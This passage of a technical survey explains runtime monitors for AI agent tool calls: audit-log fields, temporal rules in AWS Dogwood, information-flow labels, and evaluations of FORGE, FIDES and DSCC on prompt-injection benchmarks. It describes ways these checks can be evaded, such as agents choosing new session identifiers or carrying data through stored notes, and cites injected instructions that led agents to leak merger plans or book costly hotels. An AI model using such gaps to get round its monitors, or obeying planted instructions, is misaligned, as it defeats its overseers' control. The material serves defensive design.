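Two histories could produce this log. In both, Dana initiated the creation of P17. In the first, Dana also initiated the approval. In the second, Omar, a manager, gave Check a token and told it to approve P17. The approval would violate DUTY only in the first history, so no program that reads only this log can give the right answer for both. Recording more file reads wouldn't help unless the new records identified the person who initiated the approval.

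This comparison is more precise than Proposition 1, which treats the required fields as the same in every run. If Prep creates P17 and nobody ever tries to approve it, DUTY holds regardless of who created it, so a complete log is enough to decide the rule even if it names no one. Proposition 1 would still classify the rule as undecidable.

A log can also have a gap that the proposition does not cover. Suppose the log records the token's owner in step 6 but no person in steps 1 to 5. One relevant record then has the person field, so the proposition no longer applies, but the monitor still cannot compare the approver with the creator. An engineer should therefore check whether two histories that require different verdicts could produce the same log.

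An auditor can report that a rule is undecidable, but a monitor has to allow or block the call. Allowing undecidable calls lets some violations through, while blocking them falsely denies the approval in the history with Omar. Blocking is the safer default for payments, but the false denials will continue until somebody adds the missing field.

A missing field is hard to restore afterwards. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later identify which agent wrote what. With all agent identifiers removed, the method's attribution accuracy was only about 21% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for the alternatives they tested. It identifies agents, not the people behind them, so it would not reveal whether Dana or Omar was behind Check's approval.

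Recording more at the time of the call seems more practical. Aegis, a monitor by several of the same researchers, stores each call's tool name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, and records blocked and pending calls as separate states. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, while a model often takes seconds to respond. But Aegis stores the immediate executor and some session context, not the full delegation chain, so DUTY could be undecidable in the invoice run if the session context did not identify Dana.

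### What current conventions record

Many engineers base their log format on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. Its unit is the span, a timed record of one operation that can refer to a parent operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for executing a tool, with eight attributes: the kind of operation, the error type, and the call's identifier, tool name, tool type, tool description, arguments and result. The arguments and result are off by default, and the result applies only to successful calls.

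These conventions are new and still changing. According to a history by the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added the details of tool calls and version 1.39 added the conventions for MCP. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. On August 21, the repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release.

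Control AU-3 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the US government's general catalogue of security controls, covers the content of audit records. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* lists its six items: what type of event occurred, when, where, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it. NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025 but left these items unchanged.

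In September 2026, Brömme published a proposal for a minimal event record designed specifically for agents. The record contains an identifier, an event type, an actor, a related agent or human role, a policy and its version, a time, a reference to the previous record, a hash of the artifact concerned, classifications of relevance, and signatures. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice it changes whenever the data change.

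The table compares these three formats with the fields that rules about tool calls need.

| Field | OpenTelemetry's tool span | AU-3 | Brömme's record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event identifier and order | Call identifier if available, times, parent span | Time | Identifier, time, previous record |
| Session | Only on the spans for model calls and agent invocations, if available | Missing | Missing |
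| Agent | On separate agent spans | Identity of those involved | Actor |
| Person and delegation chain | Missing | Identities, but no chain | Related role, but no chain |
| Tool and version | Name, but no version | Type of event | Type of event |
| Arguments | Off by default | Missing | Possibly covered by the hash |
| Resource and label | Missing | Identity of objects, but no label | Hash of the artifact, but no label |
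| Result | Error type; content off by default | Outcome | No separate field |
| Links to earlier events | Parent span, but no data dependencies | Missing | Previous and related records |
| Verdict and policy version | Missing | Outcome may include a refusal | Policy and version, but no separate verdict |
| Approval reference | Missing | Missing | Through related records |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the span for step 4 would show that some agent ran a tool with a name like "create_payment", but not the $12,000 or the number P17, so APPROVAL could not be checked. If an engineer turns on recording of arguments and results, the record is enough to check limits on single calls, the order of calls, and many running totals. It is also enough to check APPROVAL if the approval is itself a tool call with the payment and the amount among its arguments. The record still lacks the labels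 and data dependencies needed to check FLOW, and the identity of the person needed to check DUTY.

A span describes a tool's execution, so a call that the monitor blocks may leave no span. Systems sometimes keep only a sample of spans, which works for measuring speed but can drop an event that a rule depends on. Engineers can add custom attributes for the missing fields, but another vendor's monitor will not recognise their names without extra work.

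AU-3 can cover much of what an agent's log needs, but its wording is too loose to guarantee it. A record of step 6 could list Dana, Prep, Check and P17 as "associated with the event" and meet the requirement without showing who delegated what to whom. Open Security Architecture also lists an enhancement to AU-3 under which an organisation specifies additional information to record. A company could use this to require delegation chains and labels, but it would have to work out which ones its rules need.

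Of the three formats, Brömme's handles approvals best. In the worked example, record ae-0042, a human analyst gives an approval concerning an agent called remediation-agent-02. The record includes the policy version, 1.3, and references to an earlier decision session and a tool call. The proposal is conceptual, and Brömme has not tested an implementation.

If the hash covers the payment's details, a monitor can use it to check whether the payment about to be released is the one somebody approved. Changing $12,000 to $12,900 would change the hash and reveal the mismatch in step 8. But the monitor cannot recover an amount from a hash, so it could not tell whether a payment exceeds $10,000 or add several payments together. Brömme allows extra fields for each type of event, which a company could use to store the amount. The company would also need to add the delegation chain before it could apply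 DUTY, because an actor and one related role cannot represent the path from Dana through Prep to Check.

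## Rules that depend on earlier calls

Under history-based access control, what a user or program may do next depends on what it has already done. Researchers developed the idea to restrict financial analysts and downloaded programs long before anyone deployed AI agents, and rule languages for agents now use much the same conditions.

### The Chinese Wall

In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash formalised a practice of financial firms that advise competing companies. An analyst at such a firm may start with the confidential files of either of two competing oil companies, but after reading one company's files should not read the other's.

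Every file *o* belongs to a company, and every company belongs to a conflict class, such as oil or banking. Let *R*(*s*) be the set of files that analyst *s* has already read. Then *s* may read *o* if and only if:

for every *o*′ in *R*(*s*): company(*o*′) = company(*o*) or class(*o*′) ≠ class(*o*).

Here is the rule applied to an agent at a consultancy:

| Step | The agent asks to read | Companies read so far | Decision |
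| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Northfield Oil's budget | None | Allow |
| 2 | Harbour Bank's loan book | Northfield Oil | Allow, because banking is a different class |
| 3 | Southgate Oil's budget | Northfield Oil, Harbour Bank | Block, because Southgate competes with Northfield |

If the agent had started with Southgate's budget, the monitor would have allowed that and blocked Northfield's.

The reading rule has a gap because one agent can copy Northfield's figures into Harbour Bank's file, where a second agent, which works for Southgate and Harbour, can read them. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that an analyst may write to one company's files only if the analyst cannot read confidential files of any other company. This closes the gap, but it also prevents anyone who has read two companies' files from writing to either.

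### Programs that lose rights as they run

*History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) describes Deeds, a system for controlling programs that a computer downloads and runs, such as Java applets in web pages. Deeds kept a selective history of each program's requests and used it to decide which later requests to allow. One policy let a program connect to a remote site only if, among other conditions, it had not tried to open a local file that it did not create. A downloaded text editor could then open files and a downloaded chat program could use the network, but a program that had opened the user's files could not send them to a remote site.

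*Access Control Based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) deals with code that has already finished. Java and similar systems checked a request by inspecting the stack, the chain of functions that have started but not finished. Suppose a trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes that file. If the plug-in returns the name of the password file, the check allows the deletion, because the plug-in has left the stack by then and only trusted code remains on it.

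Their remedy is to track a set of current rights *D*, which shrinks whenever less trusted code runs. Running code with rights *S* changes *D* to *D* ∩ *S*. In the example, {read, delete} ∩ {read} = {read}, so the program no longer has the right to delete after the plug-in returns, unless trusted code explicitly takes responsibility for restoring it.

An agent that reads an invoice from outside the company is in the same position as that program. The tool that fetched the invoice has finished, but an account number in the text can still determine where the next payment goes. Revoking payment rights after every untrusted read would be safe, but the agent could never pay an invoice. The scheme works only if someone specifies when to restore those rights, for example after a lookup confirms the account.

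### Three rules in Dogwood

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds conditions about earlier tool calls to the policy language Cedar. AWS's gateway service, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, supports both languages. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Dogwood's interpreter evaluates each temporal condition against the history and puts the result in a request field that Cedar then uses, so Cedar itself remains stateless.

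According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a rule can refer to three kinds of event. The gateway records a `request` for each authorised call, a `response` when the tool succeeds, and an `error` when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. Only a `response` contains the tool's output. Each rule is a `permit` or a `forbid`. The gateway denies any call that no `permit` covers, and a matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`.

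The rules below use Dogwood's documented syntax, with tool names invented for the invoice run. The first, an ordering rule, lets an agent create a payment only to an account that the vendor bank file returned within the past hour.

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Pay___create_payment", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Bank___read_vendor"::response{
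    eventResource: resource,
    output.account: context.input.account
  }
};
```

The condition `formerly within 1h` is true if a matching event occurred in the past hour. The last line of the condition compares the account in the earlier result with the account in the candidate action. A fraudster cannot redirect the payment by putting a different account number on the invoice, because the number has to match one from the bank file.

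The running total below forbids a payment that would take the session above $20,000 in 24 hours.

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Pay___create_payment", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum a for (a: Long), (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"Pay___create_payment"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: a } && tp(t)))) == spent
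    && spent > 20000
};
```

The sum includes the candidate action. The variable `t` is an event's position in the history, which presumably keeps two payments of the same amount from counting as one.

The last rule forbids an agent from sending outside email after it has read confidential data. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes the same idea for a healthcare agent, which may not call external systems once it has read a patient's chart.

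```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Mail___send_outside", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"Bank___read_vendor"::request{
    eventResource: resource }
};
```

The company also needs plain permits for reading the bank file and for sending email. With all these rules in place, the gateway would handle a session as follows.

| Time | Candidate action | Relevant history | Decision |
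| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | Pay $9,000 to account 4471, copied from the invoice | No result from the bank file | Deny |
| 10:01 | Read the vendor's entry in the bank file | None needed | Allow; the result contains account 8820 |
| 10:02 | Pay $9,000 to account 8820 | Account matches; total $9,000 | Allow |
| 10:05 | Pay $8,000 to account 8820 | Account matches; total $17,000 | Allow |
| 10:06 | Pay $5,000 to account 8820 | Account matches; total $22,000 | Deny |
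| 10:07 | Email the vendor | Bank file request at 10:01 | Deny |

The ordering rule looks for a `response` because it needs the account number, which only a response contains. The email rule looks for a `request` because the gateway records a response shortly after the call completes, so a rule that looked for responses could miss a call that had just finished. AWS advises callers to wait for a response before they issue a call that depends on it, but a security rule should not rely on an untrusted agent to do so. A late record does less harm to the ordering rule because it can at worst cause a false denial.

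Like the two-state automaton for the bank file, the email rule blocks harmless messages too. It can also lapse too early, because a condition can look back at most 24 hours, but a session ends only after 24 hours without activity. If a session stays active for two days, the agent could email the vendor on the second day with the bank details still in its context.

AWS's documentation also has a rule that blocks either of two tools once the other has run. This comes close to the Chinese Wall, but it applies only within one session and for at most a day, while a conflict of interest between two clients can last for years.

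### Log-only mode and other limits

A badly written rule can block legitimate work as soon as it takes effect. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to test a rule on real traffic without enforcing it. The gateway evaluates the rule on every request, logs the result and counts how many decisions the rule would have changed. AWS treats a sustained count of zero as a sign that enforcing the rule will not block current traffic.

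For a rule that depends on earlier calls, a count above zero can overstate how much work the rule would block, because in log-only mode the calls it would have refused go through and stay in the history. Suppose that Prep proposes another $3,000 payment at 10:08. With enforcement, the gateway has already refused the $5,000 payment, so the total comes to exactly $20,000 and the new payment passes. In log-only mode, the $5,000 payment went through, so the total is $25,000 and the gateway counts a second changed decision.

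AWS's *Temporal policies* lists quotas of 25 temporal policies per policy engine and three temporal operators per policy. InfoQ reports that evaluation can take longer as the event log grows, and that AWS's automated reasoning tools, which can analyse a set of Cedar policies mathematically, do not work on temporal conditions. AWS built Dogwood as a separate language for that reason. The open-source interpreter is meant for testing, and anyone who builds a production system around Dogwood has to supply trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage.

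*LEANGUARD* (2026) uses three similar operators: PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE. A machine-checked proof shows that its evaluator returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the rule. The proof doesn't show that an administrator wrote the right rule.

In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes whole sequences of calls, and the monitor allows a call only if the calls so far, including that one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. This blocks sequences that nobody thought to forbid, but the policy's author has to anticipate every legitimate one. Sapien makes this easier with placeholders that expand into further rules while the agent runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a monitor that checks each call while the model is still generating it, and gives the model feedback so that it can produce a compliant one. As *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents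 Using Contracts* (2026) points out, this requires control over the model's individual output tokens, which companies that use a model through an online service often lack.

### Flags, counters and sets

The monitor can apply all three rules without consulting the full log at each decision. It needs a flag for the email rule that switches on when the agent asks for the bank file, a running total for the cap, and the set of accounts returned from the bank file for the ordering rule. For the Chinese Wall, it can store one company per conflict class, here {oil: Northfield, banking: Harbour}.

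In each case the monitor replaces the history with a summary *m*, as a security automaton does with its state. A function *d*(*m*, *c*) decides on the candidate action *c*, and *u*(*m*, *e*) updates the summary after each event *e*. A summary is sufficient for a rule if any two histories with the same summary would lead to the same decisions from then on. Leaving time limits aside, the flag is sufficient for the email rule because the rule doesn't depend on how often the agent read the file. The Chinese Wall doesn't depend on the order of the reads, so a shallow-history automaton, which stores only the set of past events, can enforce it.

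Rules with time windows require the monitor to keep more state. To compute a total over the past 24 hours, the monitor has to subtract each payment once it is a day old, so it must keep the time and amount of every payment in the window. It could instead keep one subtotal per hour. That takes 25 numbers however many payments there are, but some payments would count for up to an hour too long.

A summary records only what it was designed to track. If the company decides at noon that reading personnel files should also block outside email, the bank file flag doesn't show whether the agent has already read a personnel file. A full log would show this if it covered those reads.

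When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, the AWS gateway invalidates all active sessions under that policy engine, and the caller has to start a new session with an empty history. Switching a rule from log-only mode to enforcement is also an update, so it should have the same effect. Starting over is safe for the ordering rule, because the agent only has to look up the account again. But it also resets the running total and allows outside email, even though the agent's context may still contain the bank details. Deeds, by contrast, let administrators change policies while the programs were running.

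### Two payments at the same time

Payments can exceed a cap even when the rule and the stored total are both correct. For example, if the cap is $20,000 and two agents each propose a $12,000 payment at the same moment, two copies of the monitor that share one stored total can both read it before either updates it, and so approve $24,000.

| Moment | Copy A | Copy B | Stored total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
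| 1 | Reads the total: $0 | | $0 |
| 2 | | Reads the total: $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $12,000 is within the cap: allows | | $0 |
| 4 | | $12,000 is within the cap: allows | $0 |
| 5 | Writes $12,000 | | $12,000 |
| 6 | | Writes $12,000 | $12,000 |

The agents have paid $24,000, and the stored total is wrong as well. The monitor would allow another $8,000, for $32,000 altogether.

The cause is the gap between reading the total and writing it. The monitor has to do both in one atomic step, meaning that no other process can read or change the total in between:

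```
atomically:
  if total + amount <= 20000:
      total = total + amount
      allow
  else:
      block
```

The first payment to arrive raises the total to $12,000. The second would raise it to $24,000, so the monitor blocks it. Most databases can check and raise the total in a single conditional update.

The atomic step also has to count money when the decision is made, rather than when the bank confirms the payment. InfoQ recounts an AWS example in which the cap is $5,000 and three transfers of $2,000 each arrive before any has settled. A Dogwood rule that adds up responses gets a total of zero each time and allows all three, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third.

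Counting requests can cause false denials, because a payment that fails at the bank still counts toward the cap. A monitor with its own counter can subtract the amount once it detects the failure.

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says the gateway handles at most one authorisation request per session at a time. For a rule that counts requests, this should have the same effect as the atomic step. It does not help if the two agents work in different sessions, because each session has its own total and each $12,000 payment is within the cap.

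Accessing shared state also takes time. In Fernandez's tests of the monitor that scores requests by recent behaviour, a decision took less than a microsecond with the state in local memory. The monitor handled 920,000 requests per second, but only 470 when Fernandez added a 5-millisecond delay to each state access. Even 470 payments per second would be plenty for an accounts department, so there is little reason to give up the atomic step for speed.

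### Where a session begins and ends

In AgentCore, the application that calls the gateway chooses a session identifier and sends it with each request. A new identifier starts an empty history, so AWS warns that a rate limit within a session is not a security control against a determined caller, who can reset the count by starting another session. If the harness assigns an identifier to each conversation, the model cannot change it by proposing a different tool call. But an agent that can run its own scripts with the gateway's credentials could choose a new identifier for every payment.

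AWS recommends starting with one session per conversation. A session per user works better for a daily budget, but it connects unrelated tasks. For example, if Dana's agent reads the bank file in the morning, it cannot email outsiders for the rest of the day. A session per request keeps no history, so temporal rules have no earlier calls to check.

The right boundary for the call history depends on the rule. A cap on payments to one vendor should cover everyone in the company, but the gateway ties each session to the authenticated caller, even if two callers send the same identifier. Dana and Omar could therefore each pay the vendor $20,000 without the gateway adding the payments together. The payment system is a better place to keep the total, because every payment has to pass through it. *LEANGUARD* is more flexible than the gateway because it can evaluate a condition over events that share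 a principal, a conversation or a resource. A rule about a payment can then cover every event that concerns that payment, across conversations.

An early version of Fernandez's monitor counted all of an agent's requests together, so many harmless operations in one context could lead to false denials in another. The next version kept a separate count for each combination of agent, capability and resource. When *N* agents then made the same request on a shared resource, each got two approvals, so the group got 2*N*. Fernandez regards this as a success because the total grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But these counts would be too narrow to enforce a company's fixed overall limit, since ten agents would get 20 approvals.

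Handing work to another agent can also break the history. AgentCore passes the session identifier and the original caller's identity in a signed token, so Prep and Check can share one history if both run on the platform. This works only within one AWS account and region, and any outside component in the chain has to forward the token itself. If Check runs elsewhere and starts a new session, the email rule no longer covers what Prep read.

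Stored memory carries data from one session to the next without its history. Suppose Prep reads the bank file on Monday and saves a note with the vendor's account number and payment date. On Tuesday, in a new session, it reads the note and proposes an email with both. Tuesday's history doesn't include the read of the bank file, so the rule allows the email. The company could forbid saving notes after a confidential read, but that would make the agent less useful. It could instead treat every read of stored notes as a confidential read, but that would block more email. A label stored with the note would be more precise.

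### Tests of a stateful monitor

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor called RAC in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*. As in Abadi and Fournet's scheme, rights can only shrink from step to step. A trusted system supplies the grant that begins a session, and each accepted step passes its remaining authority on to the steps that build on it. In their example, Alice lets an agent read her calendar to find free meeting times, but not contact anyone. After reading the calendar, the agent proposes to search Alice's email for context. Her ordinary permissions cover that tool, but RAC blocks the call because the authority passed on from the calendar step does not include email.

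Checking each call against the original grant would probably have caught this case too. The history is needed when the grant does not name a resource in advance. RAC accepts such a resource only if an earlier accepted step returned it and the software that runs the calls, rather than the model, verified the result. A document that merely mentions an email thread does not authorize the agent to open it.

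Zhang and colleagues tested their monitor, RAC, on a suite of 1,248 workflows they had built, 1,008 of which a correct monitor should block. RAC missed none of these, while the best alternative, which combined fixed rules with some history, missed 509. RAC's perfect score is less impressive because the same researchers designed the monitor and the tests. A second test is more informative because it used plans that a language model had generated blind. Among the plans that the researchers could classify with high confidence, RAC caught 92.8% of the workflows it should have blocked, compared with 68.8% for the best alternative. In a replay with a real file system, at least 99% of RAC's checks took less than a millisecond.

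Both percentages measure missed violations, so a monitor can score well by blocking too much. RAC currently blocks any step whose verified inputs come from more than one earlier step. In the invoice run, the amount of P17 comes from the invoice and the account number from the bank file. RAC would block the call that creates P17 if it relied on both results as inputs, even though creating the payment breaks none of the company's rules.

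## Limiting where data may flow

FLOW forbids sending anything derived from the vendor bank file to an outside address. The Dogwood email rule approximates this policy by blocking all outside email once an agent has asked for the file, but it also blocks harmless messages. To avoid blocking those, a monitor has to track labels from the data an agent reads to each message it writes.

Some data comes from more than one source, so the monitor needs a way to combine labels. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Dorothy Denning, 1976) proposed arranging labels in a lattice, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure for agents. A lattice is a set of labels with an order ⊑ and a join operation ⊔. If ℓ ⊑ ℓ′, then ℓ′ is at least as restrictive as ℓ. Data made from two sources with labels ℓ and ℓ′ gets their join, ℓ ⊔ ℓ′,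 which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

A small lattice can cover secrecy and trustworthiness together. For secrecy, public ⊑ confidential. For trustworthiness, trusted ⊑ untrusted, because an agent may do less with untrusted data. The join treats the two parts separately:

(*s*, *t*) ⊔ (*s*′, *t*′) = (*s* ⊔ *s*′, *t* ⊔ *t*′).

| Data | Secrecy | Trustworthiness |
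| --- | --- | --- |
| Public payment calendar | Public | Trusted |
| Invoice 17 | Public | Untrusted |
| Vendor bank file | Confidential | Trusted |
| Payment P17 | Confidential | Untrusted |

P17 takes its amount from the invoice and its account number from the bank file, so in each column it gets the more restrictive of their two labels. FLOW becomes the condition that an outside email may contain only data labeled public. A rule against prompt injection would use the other column. It could forbid any payment based on untrusted data, but that would stop the company from paying invoices.

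A secrecy label can also be the set of people who may read the data. The join of two labels is then the intersection of the two sets. If Dana and Omar may read one document, and Dana and the vendor may read another, only Dana may read a text made from both.

The lattice defines how to combine labels, but a monitor must still determine which data an email derives from. Because a model reads its whole prompt before proposing a tool call, any part of the prompt may have shaped that call. Monitors differ mainly in how much of the prompt they count as a source.

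### One label for the whole session

The simplest monitor keeps a single label for the session and joins it with the label of everything the agent reads. With only two secrecy labels, this monitor is the same as the earlier two-state automaton. It blocks the email in step 7 whether Prep took the payment date from the bank file or from the invoice.

The monitor also needs information on which tools read sensitive data and which can send data out. A tool's description is weak evidence because the tool's supplier wrote it. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) collects better evidence in four stages: the description, the system calls the tool makes, its effects in a mock run, and its source code. It converts the results into structured facts that a monitor can use in rules, such as a rule that forbids network access after a tool reads sensitive data.

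The test of tool vetting used 16 examples, half of them malicious versions of real open-source tools with unchanged descriptions. Using everything except the source code, the logic rules classified 14 of the 16 (88%) correctly. Adding the source code exposed more risky behaviour, but it also led the rules to block more of the benign tools with broad capabilities. Session labels depend on this vetting because they cannot stop a leak through a tool that the monitor wrongly treats as offline.

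Ravindran and Deochake also tested runtime decisions on 20 scenarios, some of which combined individually harmless calls. Logic rules, hand-written scoring code and a language model judge all classified every scenario correctly. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations and about whether a tool's effects matched its declared behaviour. So the test supports having a rule about combinations of calls more than any particular way of writing one.

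*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design called DSCC. Each tool's policy includes the highest of four secrecy levels the tool handles, whether its data must stay inside the organisation, and which network zones it may run in. Before a session starts, DSCC combines the policies of all the tools the agent has requested. It takes the highest secrecy level and keeps only the zones that every tool permits, so adding a tool can tighten the combined policy but not loosen it.

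Combining the whole set at once catches conflicts that checking pairs would miss. If three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, every pair shares a zone, but no zone is allowed for all three.

During the session, DSCC keeps a secrecy level *C* and a flag *φ* that forbids outside transmission. When the agent accesses a resource with level *C*ᵣ and flag *φ*ᵣ, the update is:

*C* ← max(*C*, *C*ᵣ) and *φ* ← max(*φ*, *φ*ᵣ).

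If the flag is set and the agent calls a tool that can send data outside, DSCC blocks the call and ends the session.

DSCC would not let the invoice run start, because it rejects any set of tools that combines data at the "confidential" level or above with a tool that can reach outsiders, and Prep needs both the bank file and email. The payment tool may also count as outbound, since it sends account numbers to a bank. If the run started anyway, the blocked email in step 7 would end the session, so Prep could not release the payment in step 8 either. The company would have to handle the bank file and the vendor correspondence in separate sessions.

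Schneider and colleagues measured how often the initial check rejects combinations of the 16 policies in their sample catalogue. In the default mode, which requires every tool to be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session, the check rejected 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. In a looser mode without this requirement, it rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These are shares of possible combinations, so they don't measure how many attacks DSCC stops or how much real work it prevents. They also depend on how the catalogue spreads its tools across the secrecy levels.

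There is less evidence for the runtime part, which is supported only by three walk-throughs. In one, an agent queries confidential salary data and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The initial check should have prevented a session with both of those tools from starting, so the walk-throughs appear to show the runtime part in isolation.

### An event graph

A session label does not track which events influenced which. Suppose a third agent, Desk, works in the same session as Prep and Check. Desk has received the invoice but nothing from Prep, and it proposes to email the vendor about the invoice's due date. A session label blocks the email because Prep has read the bank file, but a monitor with a record of dependencies can allow it.

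*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor, called FORGE. It stores a run as an event graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results. An arrow from *u* to *v* means that *u* happened before *v* and may have influenced it. FORGE derives these arrows from the order in which each agent or tool acts, the messages that agents receive, and the link between each tool call and its result. Two events with no path between them count as concurrent, even if one has an earlier time in the log.

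Administrators write FORGE policies in Datalog, a logic language from database research. A Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right, and the conclusion holds if all the conditions hold. FLOW takes three rules, here with invented names:

```
Secret(e) :- ConfidentialInput(e).
Secret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Secret(f).
Deny(a)   :- OutsideEmail(a), Secret(a).
```

The second rule is recursive, because it uses `Secret` to define `Secret`. This lets the label travel along a chain of any length. For step 7, let `e3` be the result of reading the bank file, `m` the model's message requesting the email, and `e7` the email itself. The graph supplies these facts:

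```
ConfidentialInput(e3).
DependsOn(m, e3).
DependsOn(e7, m).
OutsideEmail(e7).
```

The first rule gives `Secret(e3)`. The second gives `Secret(m)` and then `Secret(e7)`, and the third gives `Deny(e7)`. Datalog always finishes such a derivation on a finite set of facts, so the monitor always reaches a verdict.

When an agent proposes an action, FORGE follows this procedure:

1. Find the message that requested the action.
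2. Wait until the policy engine has received every event that leads to that message in the graph.
3. Collect facts about the action, the authenticated identity behind it, and those earlier events.
4. Derive everything that follows from the facts and the rules.
5. If the result includes `Deny`, block the action and return the reason to the agent. Otherwise, release it if the result includes `Allow`, and apply a default decision if the result includes neither.

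Step 2 makes the monitor wait for the record of the bank file read before it evaluates the email. The wait is short in practice. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action runs if the policy denies it, provided every relevant action passes through the monitor and the graph is accurate. An extra arrow in the graph may cause a false denial. A missing arrow can hide a leak, and FORGE can miss arrows if a function starts several tasks at once and the software does not record the messages those tasks send.

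The graph distinguishes Prep's email from Desk's, but it cannot distinguish between two emails that Prep writes after reading the bank file. FORGE treats each model output as depending on every message in the model's input history. Once the bank file is in Prep's history, every later message from Prep depends on it. The rules above therefore block Prep's email even if Prep takes the payment date from the invoice. Within one model's context, the graph gives the same verdict as a session label. A monitor needs information about individual arguments to distinguish such emails.

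### What two policies cost on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues compared a policy based on the label of the whole context with one that examines individual arguments. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in tool results. They ran each configuration through five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, all with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

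All the figures in this table include a simple defence built into the benchmark, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Filter that limits which tools the agent may use | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with the whole-context policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
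| FORGE with the per-argument policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Without the repeated request, the per-argument policy reduced attack success from 25.2% to 1.7%, and ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.0% to 57.3%.

The two FORGE policies stopped nearly the same share of attacks, but the per-argument policy let the agent finish almost twice as many tasks. The whole-context policy follows rules from FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, and rejects any consequential call once the context contains untrusted content. Reading one web page can therefore prevent the agent from doing what the user asked.

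The per-argument policy requires that the user requested this kind of action and that its destination appears in the user's request or in a record the operator maintains. If Dana asks Prep to email billing@vendor.example, Prep may use that address even after reading an untrusted invoice, because Dana supplied it. FORGE confirms this by finding the address in her request. It does not have to trace how the model arrived at the address, which avoids the problem that every output depends on the whole context.

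Some requests describe a target without naming it, such as "delete the largest file". The policy then works out the largest file from the tool's listing and compares it with the agent's choice. At first, the agent could delete the file, request a new listing and delete the next largest. The policy now blocks the action if any listing in the context points to a different target. Some other criteria are still not covered. In one travel task, the user set a maximum hotel price, but the policy had no rule for prices, so it did not stop the agent from following an injected instruction to book the most expensive hotel.

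These checks protect the user's intentions from an attacker but do much less to keep data secret. If Dana asks for an email to the vendor, the vendor's address passes the check whatever the email contains, even account numbers from the bank file. The 62.5% therefore comes from a different kind of policy from FLOW, and a company that needs to keep the file secret should not expect to get that 62.5% back by switching policies.

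The tool filter uses a language model to choose the necessary tools based on the user's request. It preserved more ordinary work than either FORGE policy. But it cannot stop an attacker from misusing a tool that the task needs, and its protection depends on which tools the model chooses.

Much of the drop in task completion comes from agents failing to recover after a refusal. In ordinary runs where FORGE refused something, agents completed 36 of 151 under the per-argument policy and 10 of 287 under the whole-context policy. Refusals can also help if the rule matches what the task requires. On a customer-service benchmark with rules about cancellations and refunds, FORGE raised the average success rate on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%, and on retail tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%. An agent that tried to cancel an ineligible booking got an explanation and could correct itself.

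In a separate test of secrecy, an agent had to summarise a document that contained a planted instruction to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. FORGE prevented the leak in all five trials of each configuration tested, and the agent still completed an ordinary email task every time. Five trials are too few to estimate a failure rate well, since a defence that failed 45% of the time would still pass all five about once in twenty attempts. The main reason for confidence is that the monitor applies the rule the same way each time, provided it receives the right facts.

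### Labels on individual values

The most precise monitors label individual values and keep sensitive ones out of the prompt of the model that plans the work. That model works with names for those values instead of their contents.

When a tool returns data whose label would restrict the agent's later calls, FIDES stores the data in its own memory and gives the model only a variable name. The model can use that name as an argument in another call, and FIDES substitutes the stored value and its label just before the call runs. FIDES shows the model a result directly if doing so would not change the context's label.

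The invoice run could go as follows:

1. Prep reads the invoice. FIDES stores it as `invoice`, with the label (public, untrusted).
2. Prep reads the bank file. FIDES stores it as `bank`, with the label (confidential, trusted).
3. A second model extracts the due date from `invoice`, and FIDES stores it as `due`, with the label (public, untrusted).
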